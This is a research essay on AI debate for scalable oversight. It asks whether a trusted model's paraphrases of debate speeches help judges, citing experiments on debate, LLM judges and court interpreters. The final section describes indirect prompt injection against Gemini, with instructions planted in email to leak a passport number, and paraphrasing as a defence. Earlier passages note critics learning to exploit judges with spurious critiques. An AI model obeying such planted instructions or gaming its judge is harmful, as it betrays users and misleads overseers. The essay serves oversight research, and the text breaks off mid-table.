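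The 40% does not apply to all of LLM-AggreFact, because Zhang and colleagues left out texts with only one sentence, so their mixture had just 644 texts. One person's review of 28 sentences is also a small sample. But a similar test within sentences also found sentences that people had accepted even though part of the sentence was unsupported. The benchmark counts a false alarm when a checker correctly rejects such a text, so the true false-alarm rate may be lower than 11%.

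Labels can also be wrong in the other direction. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, including all 11 in LLM-AggreFact, and found that 6.7% had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous. In its AggreFact-CNN sample, correcting labels and removing ambiguous cases reduced the number of texts labelled unsupported from 47 to 21. This casts doubt on GauntletScore's largest gain, which depends on its flagging 33 of the 57 claims labelled unsupported in that dataset, compared with Reader A's 21.

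After the clean-up, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth place among nine checkers, and OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4 on a measure similar to balanced accuracy. Part of that rise was inevitable, because Seo and colleagues reviewed only the labels that at least one of four models disagreed with. Wrong labels that all four agreed with stayed in the data. Even so, differences of a point or less between the leading systems mean very little. Wrong labels alone can't explain why the best systems stop near 80%, since a perfect checker would still score about 93% if 7% of the labels were wrong and the errors were evenly spread.

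The same weakness affects the spot checks in a fidelity audit. A person who reads a whole paraphrased speech and asks whether it seems fair will probably overlook one inflated claim among 15, so it is safer to have people compare the texts one claim at a time. They also need to read carefully. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, paid crowdworkers to mark errors in short hotel descriptions, and only 24% passed the attention checks. When experts reviewed 60 of the marked errors, 32 were not errors.

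### Short speeches may be easier to check

A speech with 15 claims is probably 200 to 300 words long, and its paraphrase makes roughly the same points in the same order, so a checker has less text to search than in a long article. In Hobbs and Hinson's results, Reader A's balanced accuracy was 80.2% for documents under 200 words and 74.7% for documents of 800 words or more. Reader B showed a similar drop. The mix of datasets also changes with length, so length doesn't account for all of the difference.

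Deußer and colleagues also tested Jev on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. It was right about 85% of the time. This is plain accuracy, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 78.6% on LLM-AggreFact, but it suggests that short pairs are somewhat easier, if far from trivial.

The choice of checker can matter more than the length of the text. On another set of short hotel descriptions, Schmidtová and colleagues compared automatic scores with the share of people who saw an error. An older entailment classifier correlated at only 0.08 with the human judgments, and a newer one at 0.67. Counting shared words did nearly as well, at 0.63, but would be useless in an audit because a neutral paraphrase is supposed to change the words.

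Splitting a speech into separate claims can leave some of them too unclear to verify on their own. Seo and colleagues discarded about 42% of their original examples for this reason, including "This is not considered overpopulation", which had nothing to show what "this" meant. Debaters will often write sentences like "It ended in March", so the checker needs the surrounding sentences from both texts.

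Errors in a trusted model's paraphrases may also be subtler than those in LLM-AggreFact. A summariser may swap two people or invent a fact, while a trusted model that follows a speech sentence by sentence is more likely to change a "may" or lose a qualification. Before relying on an audit, operators could remove some hedges from faithful paraphrases of real debate speeches and count how many of these changes the checker catches, although planted errors may still be easier to spot than the ones a trusted model makes by itself.

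## Debates judged without rewriting, and what debater objections could add

An audit that misses two or three distortions per debate could still be worthwhile if judges who read the debaters' own words made many mistakes because of the wording. In the main debate experiments since 2024, judges read the original text, so the results indicate how often judges reach the right verdict from that text alone. Some experiments also give clues about why judges get the other verdicts wrong.

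### People do better after a debate, but many stay wrong

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against journal articles. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics. Each judge called a claim true or false, read three rounds of argument with a chance to ask questions, and then decided again. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides and cited sources. In the comparison condition, known as consultancy, a single copy argued for a side picked at random.

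Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Most of the difference came from people with mainstream views, who ended at 71.1% after debates and about 56% after consultancies. Sceptics ended at 69.0% and 64.3%, a gap that could be due to chance. One-sided advice was most harmful when the consultant contradicted people who had started with the right answer, only 49% of whom kept it.

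Among people with mainstream views, 8.6% of debates also turned a right answer into a wrong one (this figure is unrelated to the 8.6 points in the detective debates). Rhetoric caused at most that many reversals in this group, but it may also have kept some mistaken people from changing their minds.

Carro and colleagues tested harder material, 100 pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of their 507 participants began with a mistaken general belief, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. Among people who each judged one debate on their own, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Those percentages fit 38 and then 53 right answers from 92 people, so the improvement is statistically significant, but the final score isn't clearly better than chance. After consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

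Combining several people's verdicts helped more than discussion did. When Carro and colleagues weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people talk afterwards brought no measurable improvement. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, which used an easier test, single human judges were right in 88% of debates and weighted groups in 95% to 98%. Adding judges costs money, but it avoids the risk of a paraphrase misstating what a debater said.

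### How many of the remaining errors plainer prose could fix

That 2024 experiment also included a review of every debate that a human judge had got wrong, about 12% of the total, with one or more causes recorded for each error. The honest debater had chosen poor quotations from the source in 67% of these debates and had not properly answered its opponent in 26%. The judge had misread or overlooked something in 25%, and the debate was hard to follow in 9%.

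A neutral paraphrase can't supply a better quotation or an answer that the debater never gave. If it fixed every debate that was hard to follow, it would save about 1% of all verdicts (9% of 12%). If it also prevented every lapse of attention, it would save about 4%. These figures stand in for s·r, the errors that a paraphrase removes. With the invented values used earlier (one percentage point for attacks and a 2% chance that a distortion spoils the verdict), audited paraphrase would break even at between almost zero and 1.5 uncaught distortions per debate.

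The list of causes of error had no category for judges swayed by style, so some of those errors may have been counted under other causes. The debaters were fairly persuasive, because a model had picked the most convincing of 16 drafts for each speech. But nobody had trained them against the judges, and such training could make wording a much more common cause of error.

### Model judges get mixed results

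Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to language models, with Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. These are the results for judges without any instructed prior belief:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
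| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. Most of these judges already knew most of the answers, so a debate could do little to raise their accuracy, and a capable case for the wrong answer could lower it. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell about as much after consultancy, from 84.4% to 76.6%. Carro and colleagues didn't test whether wording or content led the judges to abandon right answers. The multimodal judges described earlier accepted about as many wrong answers with plain explanations as with persuasive ones, which suggests that content was mostly responsible.

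Earlier results were similar. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine tasks with 128 questions each. When the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, all but the weakest judge did better with debate than unaided. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped a little or not at all.

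### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) explains part of this uneven record. In the paper's version of debate, a model called the proposer solves a problem, and a critic of the same model type says whether the solution is correct and why. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker judge decides whether to accept the solution. The critic may agree with the proposer, and both can win.

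The problems were 976 programming tasks with hidden tests and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and must reproduce the output grid exactly. Elasky and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, where the proposer defends its solution without a critic. They also tested debates that stopped after the openings, so the judge saw only the solution and the critic's first assessment.

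They scored the judges by macro-F1, which is less forgiving than accuracy of a judge that accepts everything. For right solutions,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of right solutions accepted, FP the number of wrong solutions accepted and FN the number of right solutions rejected. Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent score for wrong solutions. If 60.8% of solutions are right, a judge that accepts them all has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

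| Debaters and judge | Task | Consultancy | Full debate | Openings only | Same verdict with and without rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.692 | 0.833 | 0.846 | 96.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.766 | 0.906 | 0.896 | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.615 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 94.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.777 | 0.791 | 0.773 | 93.6% |
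| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.752 | 86.6% |

Debate raised the scores of the top three pairings by 14 to 16 points and had no detectable effect on the other two. The gains came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. Wrongful acceptances fell by 7 to 10 percentage points as a share of all verdicts, while wrongful rejections hardly changed.

The gain from debate depends on how well the judge does without it. With simpler instructions, the Qwen3.5-35B judge did better in consultancy, and the advantage of debate halved to 7.3 points. With Qwen3.5-122B as judge, the advantage shrank to 3.3 points, or to a non-significant 1.9 with the simpler instructions. Debate scores stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 throughout.

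A reader of the researchers' online summary objected that macro-F1 favours judges who give balanced verdicts, even if they are guessing. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) responded in *When does debate help a weak judge?* by reporting balanced accuracy, and the same three pairings still gained 13 to 14 points. They also added mathematics problems, where the two gpt-oss models did gain from debate compared with consultancy. But the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after debates and 0.750 when it saw only the solution, so debate seems to have avoided the harm done by a one-sided defence without otherwise helping the judge.

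### Judges who summarised instead of checking

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. They had Claude Opus review sampled transcripts for signs of checking, such as tracing the code or deriving the puzzle's rule. No person verified these reviews, but the differences are large. In the three pairings where debate helped, judges did their own checking in 78% to 100% of their correct verdicts.

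The gpt-oss-20B judge carried out checks in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. For Qwen3-4B, the share fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. These judges treated the critic's argument as testimony and summarised it.

In one debate, the proposer's program gave the wrong output when the input n was 0, and the critic pointed to this input. The gpt-oss judge then wrote a table in which the program had a special rule for n = 0, although no such rule existed, and accepted the solution with 99% confidence. The critic's point was already short, plain and specific, so a neutral paraphrase would have changed almost nothing. Running the program with n = 0 would have shown the error.

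Even the more careful judges may defer to the critic. On code, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges accept the critic's claims without checking them, but the gap could also arise because critics probably err on harder problems, which judges would also find difficult.

The damage a distortion can do depends on how the judge uses the critique. Most changes of wording are harmless if the judge simply adopts the critic's conclusion and that conclusion stays the same. But when the judge checks the argument, the verdict can depend on one detail. If a trusted model changed "n = 0" to "very small inputs", for example, the judge would have no specific case to test. In technical debates, h could therefore be well above the 2% in the earlier example.

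These experiments provide much less evidence about rhetoric. The critics were free to agree and nobody trained them to win, so they had little reason to manipulate the judge. The same reader thought the method looked more like a grading aid than a debate, and Elasky and colleagues accept that it is not adversarial.

### Rebuttals rarely changed the verdict

Removing the rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the pairings that gained from debate. Rebuttals affected the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, more but did not make it more accurate. They moved 104 of its verdicts from rejection to acceptance and 28 the other way. Older experiments had similar results. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that cutting debates from three turns to one had no significant effect, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weak judge in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got worse after the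 second round.

If two opening speeches are enough, the trusted model has about 30 claims to paraphrase instead of 90. At the error rates used in the last section, a single fast checker would then miss about one distorted claim per debate instead of three. That helps more than adding a second checker whose errors overlap with the first's, and it requires no new component.

There are two reasons for caution. Under audited paraphrase, debaters can also use rebuttals to correct the paraphrase. And rebuttals may be more useful in training than in a single verdict, as Kenton and colleagues' 2026 results with a weakened judge suggest.

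### Who would object to a bad paraphrase

Debater objections seem like a natural addition to entailment checks because the debaters know the argument and care about the result. The debater who wrote a speech has the original text and may also have private notes on what it was trying to show. But that debater has an incentive to object only to paraphrase errors that hurt its case, while its opponent has the opposite incentive.

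| Error in the paraphrase | The speaker's incentive | The opponent's incentive |
|---|---|---|
| It weakens the speaker's case | Object | Stay silent |
| It strengthens the speaker's case | Stay silent | Object |
| There is no error | Object anyway, to get stronger wording | Object anyway, to get weaker wording |

If both debaters could object to the paraphrases, the opponent could report errors such as the lost hedge in the bus speech. Each debater would need to read the other's original speech, while the judge reads the paraphrases. Objections should concern what the speech said, not what the debater meant by it, because otherwise a debater could use them to repair a weak argument after seeing the reply.

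Nobody seems to have measured how often such objections are right. The nearest substitute is the record of Elasky and colleagues' critics, who looked for errors in solutions, not in paraphrases. Their counts give these rates:

| Critic | Wrong solutions it accepted | Right solutions it objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 27% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 37% | 16% |
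| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 53% | 4% |

Comparing two short texts is probably easier than finding a bug, so debaters might overlook fewer errors than these critics did. But false objections could be much more common. The critics had a reason to be careful, because they lost if they objected to a solution that the judge then accepted. A debater rewarded only for winning has less reason to be, and Kenton and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment in which critics trained to win learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques.

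A rough calculation shows why the opponent's objections matter. Suppose the entailment check has missed three distortions, two of which help the speaker. This split is plausible because several models inflate certainty up to twice as often as they reduce it. The speaker would want to report only the distortion that hurts their case. If debaters overlook 27% of the errors they would want to report, about 2.3 distortions remain when only the speaker can object, and about 0.8 when the opponent can too. If they overlook 53%, about 2.5 and 1.6 remain, respectively. All these estimates are optimistic if debaters tend to overlook the same errors as the checker.

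### Settling an objection means reading the original

When a debater objects to a paraphrase, someone has to compare it with the original to decide whether the objection is right. If the judge does this, the judge sees some of the debater's own words. That is harmless for the missing hedge, because the judge reads only one sentence saying that the lane "may have cut" the trip. But if the debater complains that the paraphrase left out the nurses in the rain, the judge has to read about the nurses. The judge therefore ends up reading both versions of every disputed passage.

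The trusted model could settle disputes instead, but it would be reviewing its own work. A separate model or person could settle them without showing the judge the original text, but would add to m whenever it wrongly dismissed an objection.

Debaters may repeat a mistaken objection even after someone corrects it. In one of Elasky and colleagues' puzzles, the critic worked out the right grid but misread a 6 in the proposer's matching answer as a 7. The proposer quoted the row again, but the critic repeated its objection. On a programming task, another critic left out a step when tracing correct code, then repeated the faulty trace after the proposer pointed out the missing step.

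A penalty for rejected objections would discourage bad ones. Let p be the chance that the arbiter upholds an objection, g the debater's gain if it does, and c the penalty if it doesn't. Objecting pays only if

p·g > (1 − p)·c

which means that p must exceed c/(g + c). With a penalty three times the gain, a debater needs to be more than 75% sure of success. This works only as well as the arbiter does. If the arbiter often dismisses valid complaints about subtle hedges, the penalty will silence those complaints too.

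A fairly simple experiment could measure all this. Researchers could paraphrase existing debate speeches, plant errors that help or hurt the speaker in some of them, and reward both debaters for winning. People would compare every objection with the original. The results should include separate catch rates for helpful and harmful errors, the rate of objections to faithful claims, and the share of disputes that the arbiter settles correctly. Repeating the test after training would show whether debaters learn to abuse the system. The speeches could come from the data published by Carro and colleagues or the saved transcripts that Elasky and colleagues released with their code.

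### Quotations that a script can check

A script can settle some disputes about a text without a judge, such as whether a row contains a 7 or a speech contains the words "may have". Debate researchers were already using this kind of check in 2024. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, the debaters argued about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read, and put quotations from the story between special tags. A script converted the quotation and the story to lower case, removed punctuation and looked for an exact match. It then marked the quotation as verified or unverified, and the researchers told the judges to trust only verified ones. Kenton and colleagues used a similar tool in experiments the same year.

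Of 16 human judges who answered a survey, 13 said they relied mostly on these quotations. The GPT-4-Turbo judge was least accurate when debaters could only argue, more accurate when they could argue and quote, and most accurate when they could only quote. The debaters' own prose seems to have helped the wrong side more than the right one. That supports cutting the prose back, although the experiment removed it altogether instead of paraphrasing it.

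An exact match proves only that the quoted words are in the source. Consultants defending wrong answers often quoted accurately but left out passages that contradicted those answers. Model judges also sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite their instructions.

A trusted model could use the same method by keeping the most important words of each claim in quotation marks. In the bus paraphrase, the new lane "may have cut the trip to the hospital by four minutes", and a script would confirm that the speech contains this phrase. This protects the hedge without an entailment model. But the script wouldn't check the words around the quotation, so a paraphrase in which the debater denies that the lane "may have cut the trip" would also pass.

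Debaters could choose which phrases to protect before the trusted model starts rewriting, which would prevent some disputes. A limit on the number of protected words would stop them from protecting every flourish. But a speaker who benefits from losing a hedge won't protect it, so the opponent would also need to be able to mark phrases in the speech.

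## Showing the judge both versions: summaries beside sources, and court interpreters

Protected quotations show the judge a few of the debater's own words. A judge who sees both versions can read the full original beside the paraphrase and spot a lost hedge without waiting for an entailment check or a debater to flag it.

A judge who reads only the paraphrase can't check it against the original, however capable the judge is. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a study from the company Hosho, measured how much less accurate judges are without the source text. On 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, three model judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 when they saw only the claim, and 0.775 to 0.795 when they also saw the source document. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the document it did far worse than the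 cheapest judge did with it.

In one of their examples, a system looked up the cost of adding a second floor to a house and answered that its sources didn't give one. A judge read this careful answer three times and found nothing wrong. It objected only when it saw the sources, one of which gave a price per square foot.

### When two texts are better than one

Let k be the share of the paraphrase's benefit that is lost because the judge also reads the rhetoric. Let q be the share of the harm from distortions and attacks that the judge avoids by having the original. In the notation used earlier, the gains in accuracy over original only are

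audited paraphrase: s·r − (m·h + a)

both versions: (1 − k)·s·r − (1 − q)·(m·h + a)

If k and q are equal, the second gain is a fraction of the first, and showing the judge both versions performs somewhere between the other two arrangements. It can be the best of the three only if the judge's ability to catch errors using the original is greater than its susceptibility to the original's rhetoric.

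The result depends heavily on k and q. With the invented values from the first calculation, audited paraphrase removed 4 points of error and added 3.7, which put it 0.3 points ahead of original only. If k is 25% and q is 75%, showing both versions comes out 2.1 points ahead of original only. If k is 75% and q is 25%, it comes out 1.8 points behind.

In training, a high k would also keep rewarding rhetoric.

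Nobody seems to have measured k or q in a debate. The nearest evidence comes from judges who saw two texts for some other purpose.

### A correct summary beside the article

Kumar and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to find the errors in 310 summaries of news articles. People had already labelled 320 of the summary sentences as wrong and 312 as correct. Each article also came with a reference summary, a correct one written by a person.

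| Shown with the summary | Correct sentences flagged as wrong | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
| Article | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Reference summary | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| Article and reference | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

Precision is the share of the judge's complaints that were justified. Seeing the article raised it by 0.195, but adding the reference then lowered it by 0.160, erasing 82% of the gain. Balanced accuracy lost 74% of its gain. With both texts, the judge found 93% of the errors, up from 84% with the article alone, but it also complained about more than twice as many correct sentences. This can't be explained only by a greater readiness to complain, because the judge's ability to tell wrong sentences from correct ones, measured by the d′ introduced earlier, fell from about 1.5 to 1.0.

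So this judge mostly inherited the faults of the weaker text. Two repeat runs gave nearly the same scores. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the judge leaned on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than finding the right passage in an article. A correct sentence about something the reference had left out would then look unsupported. They didn't test this explanation. The extra length probably wasn't the problem, since in another test, adding ten irrelevant documents to the true source lowered recall by only 5 points.

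A reference helped when each question had a single correct answer. On 500 pairs of right and wrong answers, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.852 with the relevant background knowledge, and adding the correct answer as a reference raised it by 0.051. Some of that gain arises because the judge can simply match the right answer to the reference.

A neutral paraphrase falls between these two cases. Its wording can vary, but it is supposed to contain every claim in the speech, so a judge has less reason to distrust a claim merely because one text omits it. It will still leave some things out, such as the nurses in the rain, and a judge who relies on the paraphrase may discount them even where they are evidence. The paraphrase is also likely to be easier to read than the speech. A judge who relied on it for that reason would resist the rhetoric fairly well but overlook the changed hedge, so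 k and q would both be low.

The 82% may not apply directly to debate for other reasons as well. The judge was looking for errors in a text, not choosing between two answers, and nobody had written the articles to win an argument. The result also comes from one model and one collection of summaries.

The study's predictions also had mixed results. Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 specific predictions in advance and tested 81. Only 32 met the thresholds they had set, and most of the quantitative predictions from their theory failed, but they correctly predicted that adding the reference would not help.

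### Restating the evidence before judging

In another of their tests, which sounds closer to paraphrasing, the model restated the source document in its own words before judging a summary. The summary itself stayed unchanged, so this resembles a judge taking notes on the evidence more than a trusted model rewriting a speech.

On long documents, balanced accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665 with the restatement, which Kumar and colleagues had expected to help. It fell even though the restatements were largely faithful, with a median score of 0.90 from an entailment model. On short question-and-answer items, restating made no clear difference.

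The extra writing may have distracted the judge, regardless of what the restatements said. When the judge instead restated its grading instructions at about the same length, its accuracy was another two points lower, though that gap could be due to chance.

In the summarisation test, judges did only 2.4 points better after a faithful restatement than after an unfaithful one, so a paraphrase can pass a fidelity audit without improving the verdict.

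A simple change to the layout worked better. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences of the source and required the judge to cite one for each complaint, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and recall dropped by only half a point. People running a debate could give matching numbers to the sentences of a speech and its paraphrase, then ask the judge to cite the original for each point that decides the verdict. This would probably raise q, because the judge would have to look at the original wording of those points.

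Software could also highlight where the two versions differ, but a crude entailment model would highlight nearly everything. Kumar and colleagues built a small entailment model that flagged 92% of correct summaries in one test because it treated paraphrased statements as unsupported (its balanced accuracy was 0.522).

### An official version can stop the judge from checking

A judge that has the original may not use it. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, gave model judges answers that cited internet standards and asked whether the answers were right. Newer standards had replaced some of the cited ones. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both the old and new standards, and could often infer the replacement from these.

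In some runs, the judges also saw a line from an official-looking record of which standards had been replaced. For 24 of the 48 outdated citations, the researchers had deleted the replacement from the record, so the line wrongly listed the old standard as still in force.

| Judge | Caught from the texts alone (of 24) | Caught with the texts and the faulty record (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
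| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

A paraphrase that has passed an audit would carry a similar authority. If the judge's screen labels it "audited" or "official", q could be close to zero for the errors the audit missed. The effect may be weaker in a debate, because a paraphrase of one speech doesn't answer the judge's question outright, as a line reading "in force" does.

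When Shah and colleagues labelled the record an unverified note, or warned that it was incomplete, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude caught most of the errors they had been missing. Gemma caught at most 5 of the 13 it had missed. The judges' false alarms also returned. Changing the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't help. An operator who shows both versions should tell the judge that the paraphrase may contain mistakes, and expect some complaints about paraphrases that are fine.

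### Telling the judge to ignore the rhetoric

An operator might also tell the judge to use the original only for checking and to ignore its style. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested a similar instruction, to ignore an earlier score, in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. Their judges rated texts from 0 to 5. In some runs, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a random earlier score, always below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models then gave lower ratings. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1.

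The researchers then told GPT-4.1 to ignore earlier scores and any other information about revisions. They tested this on a single summary, which the model rated hundreds of times. Including an earlier score in the prompt still lowered its ratings, by 0.46 points with the instruction and 0.43 without it. With the instruction, however, a lower earlier score no longer led to a lower rating than a higher one did.

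The same warning worked much better on a different task, in which GPT-4.1 sorted marketing messages into three categories. On 219 messages, a wrong earlier label cut its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the label was there, although the margin of error is about five points.

Telling a judge to disregard something sometimes works, but rhetoric is probably harder to disregard than an earlier score. A judge can identify a score and set it aside because it sits in its own field, whereas rhetoric runs through the same sentences as the argument. Cai and colleagues tried general warnings about persuasive explanations, and these had almost no effect.

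These experiments also give reason to doubt a compromise in which the judge reaches a provisional verdict from the paraphrases and then reads the originals to see whether anything changes. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 recheck 222 messages that an older model had misclassified. It corrected 21.6% of them without seeing the earlier label, and 11.3% when it could see it. A judge that can see its own first verdict may also be less likely to change it. Giving the originals to a fresh judge would avoid this, and any disagreement between the two verdicts would show where the wording mattered.

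### Jurors who understand the witness

Courts have long used a neutral third party to reword what an interested speaker says. When a witness in an American trial testifies in Spanish, an official interpreter translates the testimony into English for the jury. Under *In re Standard Jury Instructions in Criminal Cases No. 2005-7*, the judge tells jurors that the interpreter is "completely neutral" and works for neither side. Operators want the same neutrality from a trusted model. A juror who speaks Spanish hears both the original testimony and the interpreter's English version.

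Judges normally tell such jurors to ignore the original. The Ninth Circuit's *Foreign Language Testimony*, a model instruction for federal courts in the western United States, requires jurors to accept the interpreter's translation and "disregard any different meaning". Illinois Courts' *Testimony through Interpreter* imposes the same duty but lets jurors report mistakes. A juror who suspects a mistake writes a private note to the judge, without telling the other jurors. If the judge can't resolve the discrepancy, the official version stands.

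The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hernandez v. New York* (1991) concerned a prosecutor who didn't trust jurors to follow such an instruction. In a Brooklyn trial with Spanish-speaking witnesses, the prosecutor asked two bilingual jurors whether they could accept the interpreter as the final authority. They looked away and said, with some hesitation, that they would try, and the prosecutor removed them. The defendant argued that this was discrimination against Latinos.

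The Court ruled against the defendant by six votes to three, with only four justices joining the main opinion. It was deciding whether the prosecutor had intended to discriminate, so the ruling is not evidence that bilingual jurors reach worse verdicts. Justice Kennedy, who wrote the main opinion, called it a "harsh paradox" that someone could learn enough English to serve on a jury and then be excluded for knowing a second language. He suggested letting such jurors raise concerns discreetly with the judge.

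Justice Stevens, in dissent, made the more drastic proposal that only the interpreter hear the witness and the jury hear only the translation. This is audited paraphrase in a courtroom, and Stevens thought it would be even more effective than having jurors report mistakes.

Two other trials show what jurors can catch when they have both versions. In one, which Kennedy recounts in a footnote, the interpreter translated a word as "bar" and a juror thought it meant "restroom". The interpreter replied that jurors should listen to the English and not the Spanish. According to the transcript, the juror answered, "You're an idiot." She later claimed to have said "it's an idiom", but the court dismissed her anyway. One follow-up question to the witness settled the point by establishing that none of the conversations at issue had taken place in a restroom.

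The difference was more serious in the other trial, which the California Court of Appeal reviewed in *People v. Cabrera* (1991). The defendant was accused of lewd acts against his stepdaughter. According to the interpreter, he said that he "touched" her while trying to get her to do her chores. A juror told the others that he had actually said "pushed". The courts treated this as misconduct because the juror had brought in a translation that was not in evidence. Rubert notes in *Analyzing CALCRIM 121* that the defendant didn't dispute the interpreter's accuracy on appeal, so the appeal never settled which word was right.

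In both trials, a person who had the original noticed a change to a single word, which suggests that q is above zero for attentive human judges. But these are only anecdotes, and case reports leave out jurors who miss an interpreter's mistake and most of those who wrongly think they have found one.

Either side in a court case can hire its own check interpreter, a second interpreter who listens for mistakes, and its lawyer can object while the witness is still there to clarify. The closest equivalent in AI debate would be letting both debaters object to a paraphrase.

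### Why courts prefer one version

Rubert, a court interpreter, says the official version is binding because all the jurors should consider the same evidence and because the court keeps a record only of the English. Neither reason applies to AI debate, where every judge could receive both texts and the originals would stay on file.

A more basic difference is that most jurors can't understand the witness at all, so a court needs an interpretation even if it contains errors. A debate judge can read the original speech. The courts' preference for a single version is therefore weak evidence for hiding the originals in a debate.

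Courts also relax the rule when the translation is disputed. In its notes on the instruction, the Ninth Circuit cites a case in which jurors had to accept the translation of a recording because nobody contested its accuracy. It has a separate instruction for disputed transcripts.

### The interpreter's own style

Even a faithful interpretation has a style, and listeners react to it. *The impact of politeness in witness testimony* (Berk-Seligson, 2002) studied how people respond to testimony given in Spanish and interpreted into English. According to Open University teaching materials on this kind of research, mock jurors thought better of witnesses who used polite forms such as "sir", which interpreters often add, turning "No" into "No, sir". They also preferred witnesses whose interpreters used more formal English than the original Spanish. When the interpreter used the passive voice, they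 generally found the witness less intelligent or less trustworthy. In another mock trial, listeners trusted a defendant less when the interpretation had more hedges, hesitations and other features of what linguists call powerless speech.

An entailment check would pass "No, sir" as a rendering of "No", since no fact has changed. It would also pass "the buses were timed" as a paraphrase of "we timed the buses", and a request for neutral prose might encourage that kind of impersonal wording. If the trusted model rewrites both debaters' arguments in the same way, the effects of the rewording may largely cancel out. In court they often can't, because the witnesses who need an interpreter may all be on one side.

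In *The impact of court interpreting on the coerciveness of leading questions*, Berk-Seligson (1999) found that interpreters systematically tend to weaken leading questions, which lawyers use to control a witness's answers. This is modest evidence that rewording can weaken a persuasive tactic even when nobody asked for it to.

A court interpreter who softens a question makes a mistake, though, because the interpretation should keep both the speaker's tone and the meaning. A trusted model has to remove the tone and keep the meaning, but a hedge is part of both. If the model mistakes "may have" in the bus speech for a verbal tic and drops it, the paraphrase makes the debater's claim stronger and probably also makes the debater sound more trustworthy.

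## Cost, delay and new points of attack when every speech is rewritten, or only some

Rewriting a debate speech is optional, unlike court interpreting, so it is justified only if it improves verdicts enough to outweigh its cost. Some of the best evidence on that cost comes from Google, which tried paraphrasing as a defence for its Gemini assistant.

### Google's test of paraphrasing

Gemini can read emails and other outside text on a user's behalf, and an attacker can plant instructions in that text, such as to send the attacker the user's passport number. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested several defences. In one, a second model paraphrased the outside text before Gemini read it, much as a trusted model would paraphrase a debate speech before the judge read it. In both cases the main model sees a possibly hostile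 author's words only in paraphrase, although with email nobody argues back at the attacker and there is no verdict to get right.

The researchers generated attacks automatically in three ways. The table shows how often the best text from each method succeeded.

| Model tested | Attack A (fluent text) | Attack B (fluent text) | Attack C (includes random strings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, no defence | 82% | 98% | 84% |
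| Gemini 1.5 Flash, paraphrasing | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, no defence | 88% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, paraphrasing | 36% | 0% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, no defence | 100% | 97% | 99% |
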